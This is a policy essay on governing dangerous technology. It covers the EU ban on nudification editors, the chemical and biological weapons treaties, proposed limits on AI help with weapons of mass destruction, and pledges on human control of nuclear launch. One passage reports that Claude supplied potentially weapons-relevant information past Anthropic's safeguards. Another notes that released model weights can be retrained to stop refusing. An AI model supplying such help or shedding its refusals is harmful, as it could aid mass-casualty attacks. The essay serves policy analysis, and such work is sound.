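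An advertising agency that uses the unfiltered editor to make shampoo advertisements does nothing wrong, even though the provider broke the law by selling it. If the law banned only certain uses, the provider could have sold the editor freely.

The new rule is therefore partly a limit on capability. An authority can test the editor before anybody complains, and the company cannot defend itself by saying it never intended the result. But the preamble states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the ability to generate such images. The company may keep in its laboratory a model that can make nudes, and may sell it if the safeguards are good enough.

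It is less clear how good the safeguards must be. The clause requires them to "reliably prevent" the banned output, while the preamble also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If users tried to make nude pictures of real people a million times a month and the filters stopped 99.9 percent of the attempts, a thousand pictures would still get through. A regulator could judge the filters adequate because they stop almost every attempt, or inadequate because a thousand pictures is too many.

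According to the preamble, safeguards should match the state of the art, so the standard is likely to rise as filters improve. This should help the ban keep up with new techniques better than a list of forbidden software would. It also means a company could become non-compliant without changing its product.

### The first days of the ban

On 2 December the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. It used its powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so it was not yet enforcing the new bans. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

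Starting with the app stores makes sense, because users often find these apps there and their developers can be hard to locate. For small companies, the maximum fine under Article 5 is the lower of €35 million and 7 percent of turnover, not the higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification app with a turnover of €500,000 a year therefore risks a fine of at most €35,000, and removal from both app stores would probably hurt it more.

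National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office is responsible for AI built into very large platforms, so a new case about Grok on X would go to it. Victims can complain or go directly to court. The law firm Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed more rules or better enforcement of those it had. For Grok, existing law might have been enough, because the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce serious risks on its platform. The Commission opened an investigation under that law in January 2026, and in December Vergnolle still described the investigation as a critical test. X had announced in January, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, that it would stop the chatbot from editing images to show real people in revealing clothes. EU negotiators agreed on the ban almost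 four months after that announcement. The ban matters more for small apps and websites, which are not subject to the Digital Services Act's strictest duties.

On 2 December the Commission also published draft guidelines on the new bans and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Providers must therefore comply for at least five weeks without final guidance on what counts as an adequate safeguard.

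## Chemical and biological weapons: banning a purpose, listing substances, and limiting AI capability

The EU had to pass a new law to ban nudification because Article 5 of its AI Act covers only the uses it names. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, largely avoids this problem. It bans a purpose, so a poison unknown when governments wrote the treaty is automatically illegal as a weapon. The treaty also lists chemicals, but mainly to set what governments must declare and where inspectors look.

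The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also bans a purpose but has no such lists and no inspectors. This difference matters for proposals to ban the use of AI for weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

### A banned purpose and a list for inspectors

Article II of the chemical treaty contains the general-purpose criterion. In the text published by the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals and their ingredients "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A chemical is toxic if its action on the body can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity,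 and law enforcement. The type and quantity of a chemical must also fit the stated purpose, so inspectors do not have to rely only on what the owner tells them.

The lists are three "schedules" in an annex. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have developed as weapons and that have few other uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with wider commercial uses. Under Article II, the schedules identify chemicals for verification measures, so leaving a chemical off them does not make it legal as a weapon.

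| Case | On a schedule? | Legal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waterworks stores 20 tonnes of chlorine | No | Yes | Disinfecting water is a peaceful purpose, and the amount fits it |
| An air force drops the same chlorine on a town | No | No | The purpose is now to harm people |
| A defence laboratory keeps a few grams of a listed nerve agent to test gas masks | Yes | Yes, if the state follows the rules on declaration | Protection is a permitted purpose |
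| The laboratory keeps two tonnes of it, also "to test gas masks" | Yes | No | The amount does not fit the purpose and exceeds the one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals a state may hold |
| An agent poisons a politician with a new, unlisted chemical | No | No | The ban does not depend on the schedules |

Chlorine shows why the schedules need the criterion. It is too common to list, but OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped it on two towns in 2018. Those attacks would not have violated a treaty that banned only scheduled chemicals.

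The criterion depends on the schedules just as much, because purpose is hard to see from outside. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that the United States bombed a medicines factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. A schedule removes part of this guesswork, because a factory manager can say whether the plant makes a listed chemical and how much. If it does, the government declares the plant and inspectors can compare its records with what is in its tanks.

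A government can still get around a ban on a purpose by describing its own purpose as a permitted one. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement, which the treaty exempts. In December 2021 the treaty's members voted that using such drugs in aerosol form is inconsistent with that exemption. They did not need to amend the treaty, but their decision came 19 years after the siege.

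### What listing Novichok added

Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists reportedly developed late in the Cold War. In March 2018 someone used one in the English city of Salisbury to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Both survived, but a second poisoning in nearby Amesbury that June killed a woman. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibited using the poison, although none of the treaty's schedules listed it at the time.

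*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how Novichok agents were added to Schedule 1. The OPCW's scientific advisers had considered Novichok in 2011, but they found only conflicting published claims that nobody could verify. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two broad families of chemicals to the schedule. Russia objected that these might include fairly harmless substances and miss dangerous ones, and made its own proposal, which included compounds described in US Army patents from the 1980s. After a year of objections on both sides, Russia dropped one disputed group, and in November 2019 the members adopted both proposals by consensus.

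Nobody had to admit anything for the new entries to be adopted. They do not use the word Novichok, and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), one of the two decisions, refers only to "existing risks and threats to the Convention". Leaving something unsaid made agreement easier, as it did with UNESCO's sentence on social scoring, but here the agreed text was precise about what it covered.

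The listing did not make the poisonings any more illegal, but it changed three other things.

Before June 2020, a government could make small amounts of these agents for defensive research without declaring them as Schedule 1 chemicals. Since then, it has had to follow the treaty's strictest rules on declarations and inspections, as Costanzi Research notes, and count the agents towards its one-tonne limit. Kelle says it is unclear how many states the change affected, but infers from the OPCW's later technical work that it affected some.

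The OPCW also added data on several of the agents to its reference database. The data helps independent laboratories identify those agents in a sample, which makes an accusation of poisoning much easier to support.

The third change was in national rules. Many governments tie their licensing and export controls to the schedules, so a decision in The Hague changes domestic law more or less automatically. Norm diffusion is unusually reliable here because states have agreed in advance to follow the list as it changes.

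The new entries took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack, about as long as the EU's nudification ban took after the AI Act entered into force. The delay mattered less than the EU's because the poison was already banned as a weapon, so it affected only how closely inspectors could monitor the poison.

About two months after the update, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an unlisted relative of the newly listed agents. The American, Canadian and Dutch proposal alone covered some 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, but not this one. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete and wants members to reaffirm the general-purpose criterion.

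The criterion covered the Navalny poisoning, but nobody managed to enforce it. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia for an explanation. Russia sent a long set of documents that did not answer their questions, and 55 states then repeated the request. They did not ask for a challenge inspection, which lets a member demand a short-notice search of another's territory. It is the treaty's strongest tool, and no member had ever used it. Kelle doubts that one would have produced much more than further polarisation.

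Russia's denials are some evidence of stigma, since it did not defend poisoning as legitimate. But the stigma did not prevent a second attack with a similar weapon, and Kelle worries that repeated assassinations could weaken the norm.

The strongest evidence that the treaty changed conduct is the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which ended when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023. The selection problem applies to part of this, because Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on deep cuts in 1990. It is more plausible to credit the treaty with inspectors' confirmation that the weapons were gone, and with the destruction of smaller stockpiles such as Albania's. Syria joined in 2013 under threat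 of American air strikes, gave up about 1,300 tonnes, and kept using chlorine as a weapon.

### The biological treaty and the Soviet programme

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful or protective purposes. This is also a general-purpose criterion, so it covers a virus designed by AI as fully as anthrax. But the treaty has no agency comparable to the OPCW and no routine inspections. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the treaty "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

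The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, violated it on an enormous scale. Around the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, as cover for much of a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but no right to inspect the site, and they learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

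The Biological Weapons Convention is one of the clearest cases of the selection problem. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the treaty opened for signature, so later American compliance is little evidence of the treaty's effect. The Soviet Union was the critical state, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, and it expanded its programme after promising to end it. The Soviet organisation Biopreparat was also a clear example of relabelling, since the same institutes could make vaccines and weapons.

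The ban may still have had some effect. The Soviet government went to great trouble to hide the programme, which suggests that the treaty, or the older revulsion behind it, attached some stigma to such weapons, though not enough to stop the work. Secrecy also made the weapons less useful as a public threat, because the state could not admit to having them.

Inspections might have helped, but nobody knows how much. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, largely over access to Russian military sites. Treaty members then spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. Fluegel reports that some experts now think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. Lewis recalls that earlier planners considered restricting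 even breweries.

A purpose ban without practical measures also leaves members arguing about what to monitor. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must cover the full range of threats, including AI-enabled ones and those to agriculture. The ban is already broad enough to cover these threats, but nobody is responsible for checking compliance.

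### The American plan for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel saw a political opportunity that diplomats should use quickly, even though no expert expected AI to solve the verification problem alone.

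The White House published no plan. The United States submitted no working paper on the subject when treaty members met in Geneva that December, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the blog The Trench by a long-time observer of these meetings. Instead, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event on 15 December. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not link it to AI. The officials avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep it trustworthy. The annual meeting lasted one day because Russia had blocked its agenda.

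The 2026 talks show little sign of the plan. Shortly before the August session, CBW Events, which reports on meetings about these weapons, counted one working paper, from Iran, about attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. The chair, Brazil's ambassador, opened that session by pointing to reports that researchers had used AI to design new viruses. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates made progress on a body to review science and technology but remained divided over controls on exports of biological materials. Delegates had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

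The speech was weak evidence of American intent. The United States gave up nothing by making it, named no obligation that it would accept, and gave other states nothing to check. A written offer to open some American laboratories to a trial inspection would have been much stronger evidence.

AI could still be useful to the treaty. It can read far more scientific papers and trade records than a human analyst, and might detect that an institute is buying equipment that does not match its published research. The treaty has no inspectors, but if it did, the mismatch would give them a reason to visit, although it would not establish what the equipment was for.

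### What a ban on using AI for these weapons would add

Anyone who uses a chatbot to help make a nerve agent for an attack is already breaking the law in most countries. Both treaties prohibit the weapons however people develop them, and forbid members to assist others in acquiring them. Members must also apply the prohibitions to people on their territory. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required all states to have laws against terrorists and other non-state actors acquiring chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. (Whether a machine may decide to launch a nuclear weapon that a state lawfully has is a separate question.)

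A further promise by governments not to use AI for chemical or biological weapons would therefore have almost no depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense, if it only repeated the existing ban. States that obey the current treaties would not have to change anything, and a state with a secret programme could sign as easily as the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

The most valuable addition would probably be duties on AI developers. A company that releases a general-purpose AI model does not intend anyone to make a weapon with it, so the general-purpose criterion does not cover the company. A new rule could require the company to test the model for dangerous abilities, install safeguards and report serious misuse, much as the EU's nudification ban holds providers responsible for foreseeable results. A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced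 in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a government testing programme before release. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis.

New criminal offences could also cover conduct that may not count as an attempt under existing law. Suppose a man spends a month asking a model how to make a biological weapon but never buys any equipment. Courts in many countries would hesitate to call this an attempt, because he has done little except ask questions. Lawmakers could make it a crime to seek such help with the intention of using it, or to release a model while knowingly ignoring evidence that it gives such help. The offence of seeking help would need careful drafting, since a novelist, a safety tester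 or a frightened student might ask similar questions.

The third possible addition is a basis for cooperation. If an American company notices a suspicious user in another country, a shared offence would make it easier for the two governments to exchange evidence and decide who prosecutes. Russia proposed a convention against chemical and biological terrorism in 2016, partly to enable this kind of cooperation, but other governments did not take it up. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Such a channel helps officials reach each other quickly, but does not oblige either government to investigate an incident.

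The prospects for a treaty look poor. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, find that many of the 2025 talks on AI and security were still at the stage of agreeing on terms and identifying problems. Lewis considers calls for a treaty on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". He thinks such a treaty would need a shared sense of danger among the major nuclear powers, agreement that the danger requires action, and few participants. In his view, China believes it can manage the risks without pausing development, and Russia's position is unclear.

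Lewis may be too pessimistic about China, at least on domestic measures. In a voluntary safety framework published in 2024, a Chinese standards body advised developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training material. Chinese and American officials could therefore agree on some of what developers should do, even if neither government wants a treaty.

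### Limits on what a model can do

A ban on use does not change what the model can do. This objection is stronger for chemical and biological weapons than for most prohibited uses, because another criminal offence is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder, and the law can do little for the victims after an attack.

Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, however, and Lewis argues that even with AI, such a weapon would still be difficult to use and could infect the attacker's own side. That reasoning applies well to governments, which already have scientists and something to lose. It is less reassuring about a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible and lacks only the expertise that a good model supplies.

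NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* notes that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report documented, for the first time, misuse that could support the development of biological weapons. Google reported that one user tried to create a guide to making such a weapon. Anthropic's safeguards did not stop all such misuse. In one case, its model Claude supplied information because the research could also serve peaceful ends and was explicitly about weakening a pathogen.

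Lawmakers and companies have responded with rules that come closer to capability limits. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold works rather like a chemical schedule, in that a company may legally cross it but must then notify the Commission, assess the model's risks and reduce them.

The EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four kinds of risk that companies must always examine. Signatories define levels of risk by what their models can do, decide in advance which levels are acceptable, and test each model against them. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code,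 while Meta refused. Signatories set their own levels, so two companies can reach different conclusions about equally capable models.

California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and to report serious incidents. It does not forbid any level of capability. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

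Most of these rules allow a model to have a dangerous ability if the company controls access to it. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters over questions and answers, and close the accounts of suspicious users. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats work on general-purpose models as one part of prevention, alongside controls on biological data, specialised biological AI tools and orders for synthetic DNA. Screening DNA orders can stop someone whom the chatbot's filter missed.

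Such safeguards protect much less when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Users can then run the model on their own computers without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing, and the company cannot recall the copies.

Developers can instead remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of fairly small models. The filtered models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if given it, for example through a search tool. The method therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

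The Chinese company Moonshot similarly removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the score rose by 48 points instead of 57.5, and the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Moonshot published the new model's weights in November.

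This reduction is real but small compared with the growth in ability from one model to the next. Moonshot still deserves some credit for giving up performance it could have advertised. Hacking may be an especially hard case, because a model that understands how software works can often figure out how to break it. Removing material could work better in biology, where specialised facts matter more, but Moonshot's result does not test that.

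### The case against capability limits

The abilities that would help an attacker also help people defend against attacks and treat diseases. The AI-designed viruses that worried diplomats in August attack bacteria such as E. coli, and similar viruses might help patients whose infections no longer respond to antibiotics. Limiting a model's ability to reason about how a virus spreads makes it less useful to vaccine laboratories as well as to attackers, whereas a ban on using the model for weapons doesn't restrict the laboratories' work.

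Companies can partly separate the groups by giving verified researchers more access. Somebody must then decide who counts as a researcher, which may favour well-known universities over a good laboratory in Kampala or Hanoi. Intent is also hard to infer from questions alone. Anthropic combined technical signs, such as the pathogen involved, with social ones, such as the credibility of the user's institution and whether the user was hiding their identity. A patient attacker with a university post could pass most of these checks.

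Filters also make mistakes, and when dangerous questions are rare, even a small error rate can block far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose users ask a model 10 million biology questions a month, and 100 of these come from people who want a weapon. A filter that stops 95 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. Many people would accept that to prevent a pandemic, but they wouldn't know whether any of the 95 questions could have led to one.

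Regulators would also have to measure the ability they want to limit, and tests can give very different impressions of it. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 44 percent of questions about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions matched to their specialities. The research group Active Site then asked about 150 novices to carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

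A regulator might have banned the model after reading only the first result, or ignored it after reading only the second. Both studies are also out of date, because models have improved greatly since. A laboratory trial takes months, and a company may release two newer models before it is finished. Capability limits therefore also fall behind new techniques, a complaint people usually make about lists of uses. A threshold based on the amount of computing used in training has the same weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount.

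These difficulties are good reasons to avoid a rigid limit on biological knowledge in general. They are much weaker reasons against testing powerful models before release or leaving the most dangerous material out of training, since neither would affect ordinary users much. How much the difficulties matter also depends on whether a company publishes the model's weights. If it runs the model only on its own servers, it can correct a mistake overnight by changing a filter, but if it publishes the weights, it has to get the decision right before release.

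Rival states could also try to set any capability limit in their own favor. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. With AI, each government would prefer a limit just above its own best model and just below its rival's. Once they agreed on a limit, they would have to let outsiders test models that both countries regard as strategic assets. Governments could agree sooner on a ban on using AI for biological weapons because they wouldn't have to negotiate a threshold, but inspectors would then have nothing to measure.

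## Human control over nuclear launch: pledges and votes

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons forbid the weapons themselves. No similar treaty binds the nuclear powers, so diplomats have asked them to accept a much smaller limit, that no machine should decide to use a nuclear weapon. The United States, Britain, France and China have all accepted it. Yet when the UN General Assembly voted on a closely related text in December 2025, China abstained and the other three voted against it.

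### What the two statements cover

In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and obliges its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The three countries promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was not legally binding, and they described it as long-standing policy.

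Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed a shorter version in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed nothing, and each government published the statement in its own summary of the meeting.

In the Lima sentence, the two presidents addressed the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the use of AI in the rest of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes this distinction. NC3 includes the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the staff who assess it, the plans for responding and the links that carry an order to a submarine.

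| Stage | A possible job for AI | Lima sentence, 2024 | Three-power statement, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Judging whether a radar track is a missile | Not covered | A human must be involved if the step is "critical" |
| Decision support | Drafting and ranking possible responses | Not covered | Same condition |
| Decision | Choosing to launch | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Delegated authority | Advising a general who decides because the president is dead | Allowed | Allowed, with the same condition on the advice |
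| Execution | Sending the order to the missile crews | Not covered | A human must be involved if the step is "critical" |

Neither text specifies which human must decide. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, and both texts would permit that today. The texts also don't cover what a weapon does after launch. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean without a crew, and a human order to launch one would satisfy the Lima sentence.

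### Did anyone plan to let a machine decide?

Critics usually object that these pledges forbid something no government wanted to do. Leaders have a reason to keep the decision, since a president who hands it to a computer gives up the most important power of the office. Britain had promised human political control of nuclear weapons in its defence policy a month before the 2022 statement. In October 2024, three weeks before Lima, the Biden administration included removing humans from these decisions in a list of prohibited AI uses in national security. The selection problem therefore applies to both statements.

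But weapons designers and strategists have considered automating nuclear launch. The journalist David Hoffman reported that Soviet designers in the 1980s considered a fully automatic system for retaliating after a strike had killed the leadership. They rejected it and built Perimeter, in which sensors monitor for signs of a nuclear attack but a few officers in a bunker decide whether to launch. In 2019 two American strategists argued that the United States needed its own AI-based "dead hand". Under a North Korean law of September 2022, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. This probably refers to orders given to commanders in advance, not to a computer, but the law does not specify.

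The pledges therefore forbid an option that at least one nuclear power has seriously examined. But that option was rejected decades before anyone made a pledge, which suggests that the main reasons were fear of accidents and the wish to stay in charge.

### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted in favour.

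Mexico had tried to make the text easy to accept. When it introduced the draft in committee, it stressed that the resolution would cost the UN nothing and create no new process (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is even more demanding than the Lima sentence. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, not just of the decision to launch. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain voluntarily how they implement those policies. The resolution is not legally binding.

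Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarise the reasons that governments gave for not supporting it:

- Russia thought it premature to discuss the subject in the General Assembly before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves.
- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar.
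- Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks outside command systems too, and complained that it overlooked differences in how nuclear powers run their systems and what they disclose about them.

The objection about benefits describes the resolution accurately, since the only benefits the text mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) gives examples of other benefits the nuclear powers may have in mind, including planning and predicting when equipment needs maintenance, while insisting on human judgement in critical decisions. But the resolution does not forbid such uses as long as humans stay in control, so its failure to mention them seems a weak reason to vote against it.

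The wider scope and the call for published doctrine probably mattered more. Some states deter attack partly by keeping secret who can order a launch and how. The resolution also opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a claim nuclear powers rarely like to endorse.

Mennesson and Harjani infer from the opposition that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations that nuclear powers want to avoid. Another vote that day supports this inference for Britain and France. They neither opposed nor abstained on a broader resolution about military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, so they were apparently willing to discuss the subject at the UN and disliked the nuclear text in particular. The United States opposed both resolutions. It had supported a similar broad resolution in 2024, but *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on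 Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it now warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". Its vote on the nuclear resolution is therefore weak evidence of its view of human control over nuclear launch.

The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. It is unclear whether this led to a second resolution.

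### What a promise tells a rival

A government gives up almost nothing by promising human control. Nobody can verify that the promise is kept, because no nuclear power will let a rival examine the software in its command system. Even if one did, a technician could change the software the day after the inspectors left. The pledges therefore do badly on the usual test of costly signalling.

The pledges may still carry some information. A leader who wants to stay in charge has a reason to keep a promise of human control, so the promise is self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense. A state that meant to break the promise might still want to be believed, depending on why it would automate. If it wants to deter an attack by making retaliation certain, its enemies need to know about the automation, so promising human control would weaken that deterrent. North Korea's law fits this reasoning,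 but the Soviet Union's decision to keep Perimeter secret for years does not.

The Lima sentence may also have been a slightly bigger concession by China than its wording suggests. In July 2024 China had suspended arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, so agreeing to any sentence about nuclear weapons four months later softened that position a little. Russia, which joined neither statement, may have seen more value in waiting. Before Lima, GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* quoted an analyst who suggested that Moscow might save the pledge for wider security negotiations with Washington.

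The stages that the Lima sentence leaves out pose a harder problem. A state may be happy to keep humans in charge of launching but fear that a rival's automated warning and planning will let the rival act faster. Suppose two states each choose between a slow human review of every warning and a faster automated one. With the payoffs from Farrell and Rabin's stag hunt, each state gets 9 if both keep the human review and 7 if both automate. If only one keeps it, that state gets 0 and the other gets 8.

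Let *p* be the probability, in one state's view, that its rival keeps the human review. The state then compares two expected payoffs:

- keeping its own review: 9*p*
- automating: 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*)

Keeping the review is better for the state only if *p*, its confidence in its rival, is greater than 7/8, or 87.5 percent. A pledge would change the state's choice if it raised that confidence from 85 to 90 percent, but not from 50 to 60 percent.

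The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only cautious state. If that state has submarines that would survive a surprise attack, its payoff might be 5 instead of 0, and it would need to be only two thirds sure that the other state will be cautious too. Promises that are easy to make are therefore most useful between states that already feel fairly secure, and improving a state's ability to wait may do more for human control than improving the wording of the promise.

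The numbers are invented, but they help explain why optimists and sceptics disagree. If both governments would keep humans in charge whatever the other did, the pledge is believable but changes little. If each would automate because it feared the other, an agreement could change a lot, but it would have to cover warning and planning as well as launch, and each side would need some way to check that the other was complying.

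### A baseline, a channel and a record

Defenders of the pledges can point to benefits that do not depend on trust, such as giving officials who disagree on most issues some agreed wording to start from. The Lima wording grew out of unofficial talks that Brookings, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019. Speakers at an event transcribed by Brookings (2025) said the two teams had agreed on human control of nuclear launch before the presidents endorsed it.

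Talks between the American and Chinese governments have achieved less. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in a May 2026 commentary (CNAS (2026)) that China raised AI when President Trump met Xi in October 2025, but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth and no further talks followed. It urged the United States to reaffirm human control and let experts from both sides discuss AI in nuclear operations.

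Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported the agreement, citing US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that "SI" (superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI) "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This wording covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is looser than the Lima sentence because governments can argue about which actions are "major". According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

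Shenzhen is the best evidence so far that the principle is somewhat durable. Trump has dropped many of Biden's AI policies, and his government had voted against resolution 80/23 a year earlier, yet he endorsed a broader version of what Biden had agreed to. That could mean that human control has become hard to reject, or just that it remains the easiest thing for the two countries to agree on.

A written promise also makes a later retreat easier to notice. In February 2023 the United States published a declaration on responsible military AI that included its 2022 promise on nuclear weapons. By November, when other countries joined, the declaration no longer included that clause, probably to make it easier for them to sign. Outside experts could see what was missing and ask why, as they could if a future American or Chinese leader refused to repeat the Lima sentence. But outsiders would not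 notice if a government kept repeating the sentence while it automated everything around the decision.

### A launch decision in six minutes

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

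Suppose an AI system reads data from satellites and radars and reports that 200 missiles are approaching. It estimates that they will destroy most of the country's own land-based missiles and recommends launching those before they are hit. An officer reads the recommendation to the president, who approves it with six minutes to decide, no other source of information and no way to question the system.

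This case complies with the ban in the Lima sentence because a human made the decision. Whether it complies with the promise in the 2022 statement depends on whether anyone was involved in "informing" that decision. It probably does if officers examined the sensor data themselves, but probably not if they only passed on the machine's conclusion.

The president's approval may be worth very little as a safeguard. Suppose the system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm only once every ten years, and the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. In 1,000 years there would be about 100 false alarms and one attack, so about 99 percent of alarms would be false. A president who approved a launch because the system was "almost always right" would almost certainly start a nuclear war by mistake. An alarm would be more likely to be real during a serious crisis, when an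 attack is more likely, but the president would still need more information than the system's recommendation.

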